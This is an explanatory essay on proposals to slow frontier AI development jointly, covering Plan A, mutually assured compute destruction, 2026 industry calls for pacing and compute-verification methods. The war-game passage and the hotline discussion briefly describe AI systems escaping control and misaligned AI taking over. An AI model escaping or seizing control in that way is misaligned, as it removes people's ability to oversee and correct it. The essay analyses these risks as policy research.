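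Ordinary computers are a smaller worry. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate from Plan A that training one frontier model would require linking together 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. The largest successful training run across scattered machines has reached about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips.

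Better algorithms are a more serious problem, because they would let a hidden cluster do more with the same chips. One reader of the launch announcement argued that researchers would probably find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that Plan A would do little to stop them. Another replied that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on a lot of computing power. The plan tries to slow this research, but it also requires companies to publish their methods, which a secret project could copy. Kokotajlo's response is to let the declared projects advance just fast enough to stay ahead of any secret ones.

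### If the deal broke down

Under Plan A, companies would stop using dangerous new methods but keep building data centres. Tom Davidson objects in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that this would make a later race much faster than the one the deal had stopped. He calculates that the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The table applies the AI Futures Project's rule to an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

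| The deal breaks down in | Computing power compared with 2030 | Length of the intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 time | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | Less than a day |

Inspectors could not be sure of catching cheating that takes less than a day. The authors foresaw this problem and propose letting each country disable or destroy the other's new data centres. Chips in American data centres would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and chips in Chinese data centres would need one from the United States. The United States might also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China might build its own in Canada, so that each country could seize or wreck the other's data centres without attacking its home territory.

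The authors call this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine, but Davidson points out that the fear of retaliation that stops a country from launching nuclear weapons would here stop it from punishing a cheat, because it would lose its own data centres in return. By the late 2030s, a country punishing a cheat would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which would make up most of the physical economy.

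Kokotajlo replies that the losses should be heavy, so that nobody destroys data centres over a tariff. He expects governments to accept them if they believe a rival is about to disempower them. But he concedes that they might back down if a rival announced that it could now build superintelligence safely and was probably right. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, sees the opposite danger, that a country that knows its data centres are exposed may strike first in a crisis or respond to a false alarm. Nuclear powers, by contrast, can wait because some of their weapons would survive an attack.

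Friedman also reports that the authors estimate about a 48 percent chance that the agreement will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If that figure and the 15 percent chance of catastrophe are both right, at most about a third of those failures could end in catastrophe. Davidson's argument gives reason to fear that the share is higher, at least if the agreement collapses completely in the later years.

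Davidson would start the other way round, by banning new chip factories and data centres and letting algorithms improve slowly. If the agreement collapsed, there would then be no stockpile of computing power to race with. Kokotajlo considers this a reasonable alternative, but notes that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Plentiful chips could also allow safer designs that use computing power less efficiently, such as models whose reasoning people can read. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but he prefers to begin with the chip ban because governments could lift it later, while they would be unlikely to agree to demolish data centres they had already built.

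### Whether either country would sign

Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably do not take loss of control very seriously and believe their position will improve with time. He expects them to want a deal only if they come to fear the technology or conclude they cannot catch up. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, doubts they will come to think they cannot catch up. China leads the United States in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and many other technologies, and a rising power would need a strong reason to accept one of the most invasive agreements in history.

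One author replied to the review that whichever side is falling behind has more reason to want a deal. The American lead is down to about three months, so China has less reason to sign than Plan A assumes, and the United States has more.

Friedman objects that access to American algorithms and time to catch up would attract Beijing but are the terms Washington is most likely to refuse. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American advantage as containment. Inspections can show whether a country is complying, but they don't give it a reason to comply. Friedman adds that a president could not impose the deal alone, since private companies own the data centres, courts protect their property and the Senate has to approve treaties.

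Kokotajlo treats the exact terms as negotiable and says either side could ask for more. That answers the complaint that this particular deal is too generous to China. It does not show that terms exist that both governments would accept, and so far neither has made an offer that would test this.

Plan A also has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job, American experts consider the method dangerous, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until both agree to ban it. The reviewer asks whether the plan is to have a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The author replied that even this would be better than the present, when neither side can see what the other is doing.

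Monitoring also creates a danger at home. If people do most of their work through AI, a government with access to the data centres could read nearly everything. According to the review, Plan A would guarantee privacy for the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and provide a weaker, probabilistic guarantee for 100 million, out of about 100 billion. The author answered that the plan would still work with a much larger private share. But a government would have to be willing to give up access it had just gained.

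The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games, in which players take the parts of governments, companies and AI systems. Players representing the United States and China quite often agreed to shut AI down, but usually after an AI had already escaped. About ten games began with both countries willing to try something like Plan A, and these went better on average. In roughly two of them, the players limited computing power without checking how companies used it, and made little progress on alignment. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. The people who ran the games also wrote the plan, so the results are mostly useful as examples of how such a plan could fail.

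### What companies and governments did in 2026

Support for slowing down together grew unusually fast in 2026. On June 4, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By then, Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's code.

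On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that capabilities could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The next day, Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signers, including Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The blogger Simon Willison later put the number at 1,324.

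The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown to begin. OpenAI took the same position in a statement quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Agreement was far from complete, and on the day Zhao signed, his chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

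In September, Amodei went further and called for a slowdown. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Their support for a public proposal is better evidence than the hypothetical answers Hassabis and Amodei gave in January. However, that support did not commit any of their companies to a date or a limit.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington the same month, and the White House took steps towards a hotline for AI incidents. A hotline would let one government warn the other that an AI had escaped, or explain that a data centre failure was an accident, but it would not limit anyone's research.

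On September 29, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. None of these limits how fast a company may develop AI, so Gan expects no slowdown from them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

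In November, Amodei outlined a law for the leading American developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and it would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

The waiting period is the part that would directly slow the race. If a developer produces a much stronger model every six months and can do nothing useful while it waits, a wait of 60 to 90 days for each model would lengthen the cycle by a third to a half. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working. But if China did not wait, a single 90-day delay could erase nearly all of the current American lead.

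On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, 2026). They suggested using perplexity, an idea from Pachocki, as the measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower number means better prediction.

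Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Its co-founder Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at acting as an agent without improving its predictions. These objections are serious, since the incidents of 2026 involved agents, and a company could build more capable agents while keeping to the limit. The exchange did at least move two close competitors from discussing whether to accept limits to discussing what to measure.

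### Whether the rules would protect the leaders

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the largest companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily pay for audits and risk assessments that a start-up would struggle to afford. A government with the power to block training could also end up protecting whoever is ahead.

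Whether a rule favours large companies depends on how legislators write it. Audits that cost every company the same amount favour large ones, so a law could exempt developers whose models are well behind the frontier. A waiting period that applies only to much stronger models helps the leader's rivals, because they can catch up while the leader waits. Plan A goes furthest in helping rivals because it makes the leaders publish their methods, a requirement an incumbent would be unlikely to seek.

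If Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right that fewer competitors mean less risk, some protection for incumbents might make AI safer, though it would also concentrate power. Sacks' criticism is therefore a good reason to look closely at who would benefit from a rule, but a weaker reason to have no rules.

### Cooperation without a slowdown

Many forms of cooperation on safety would leave the pace of AI unchanged. Friedman recommends crisis hotlines, advance notice of risky activities, shared tests for catastrophic capabilities, and human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Inspectors could also visit some declared civilian data centres. He would start with narrow promises that either side can withdraw, and treat something like Plan A as a possible but distant endpoint.

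These measures require much less of each government and could prevent an accident from turning into a war. They could also help a careful developer avoid a known mistake. They would do little about a developer that knows its tests are incomplete and releases a model anyway because a rival is close behind.

A country can also slow its own companies without waiting for a treaty. Kokotajlo now regrets that Plan A begins with an international deal. He would have the United States regulate its own industry first and then ask China to match it, because a government that has already restricted its own companies is easier to believe. One rule he suggests would make companies use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20 percent for research and training. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent. Like Arbel and Tokson, he expects that if the leader slows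 down, followers who copy it will slow down too.

Chinese developers do copy American companies, but copying helps followers catch up more than it helps them take the lead. If American companies slowed to half speed, Chinese developers could probably keep their present pace until they caught up, and would have less to copy only after that. A national slowdown is therefore a plausible first step, but only while the American lead lasts.

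### What inspectors could check today

Kokotajlo says the United States and China could begin verifying a complete halt immediately by sending people to each other's data centres to confirm that the chips are cold. Such a halt would also cut off every customer. It is harder to let data centres keep serving customers while proving that nobody is using them to train a more powerful model.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one way to do this. Devices on the data centre's network record what passes between the machines, and the operator commits to a complete record that it cannot alter later. Inspectors pick random samples, rerun them on computers with no outside connection, and compare the results with what the operator declared. Sampling keeps the inspectors' task manageable. If 1 percent of the recorded work breaks the rules, 500 random samples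 have more than a 99 percent chance of including some of it.

Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that engineers have mostly agreed on a minimal version of such a system, but that the technical plans were still unfinished. The devices would sit outside the chips, so neither country would have to trust chips the other had made. Astral Codex Ten expects the technology to take one to two years, while Kokotajlo thinks a crash programme would need six to 18 months.

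| What an agreement might require | How inspectors could check it | Whether they could do so now |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in a declared data centre are off | Visit it | Yes, but its customers lose their service |
| No large data centre is hidden | Look for buildings and power use, and trace chip sales | Mostly, though some chips would stay missing |
| A data centre serves customers and trains nothing | Record network traffic and rerun samples | No, but perhaps within two years |
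| Private research follows the rules | Send in an AI auditor that reports only whether there is a violation | No, the technology does not exist |
| Weapons and other mobile devices use only permitted AI | Inspect the devices | No |
| Nobody secretly develops better algorithms | No reliable method | No |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) predicts severe political obstacles to inspecting weapons, since no military wants a rival to examine its equipment. An agreement on data centres could therefore slow superintelligence development while leaving competition in drones and other military AI largely unaffected.

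Simple totals are easier to check than the details of research, but less informative. Kokotajlo thinks a government could enforce his 80/20 rule with little technical expertise. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that the split between training and serving customers is too coarse a measure to rule out covert development. Both can be right, because a rough check may be enough for a government supervising its own companies, which it can also question, search and fine, but not for a government relying on a rival's word.

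Kokotajlo estimates that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion to develop and make, and that building it into new data centres would add 0.1 to 1 percent to their cost. Governments could require new data centres to include it now, without a treaty. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* lists equipment that would restrict existing data centres to serving customers among the projects that people have started but not finished. Until that equipment is ready, two governments that wanted to stop training would have to either switch off their chips or trust each other.
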